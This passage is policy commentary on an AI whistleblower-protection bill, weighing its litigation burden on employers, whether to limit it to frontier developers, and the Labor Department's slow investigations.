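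As for added litigation, Bullock and Arnold argue that the bill would burden companies very little, because it only requires them not to retaliate. But an employer that fires someone for a good reason may still have to defend the decision, and would need clear and convincing evidence to win if the worker's report had played any part. The bill also applies to almost any employer, not only frontier developers, so a hospital that used AI to read scans could face claims under it.

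Limiting the bill to frontier developers would reduce the number of claims, but a hospital employee who noticed that the hospital's AI software was missing tumours would lose protection. Slow investigations may be the greater problem for both workers and employers. The new complaints would go to the Labor Department's shrinking whistleblower staff. If the staff did not decide a case within 180 days, the worker could take it to federal court, where even a weak claim is expensive to defend.
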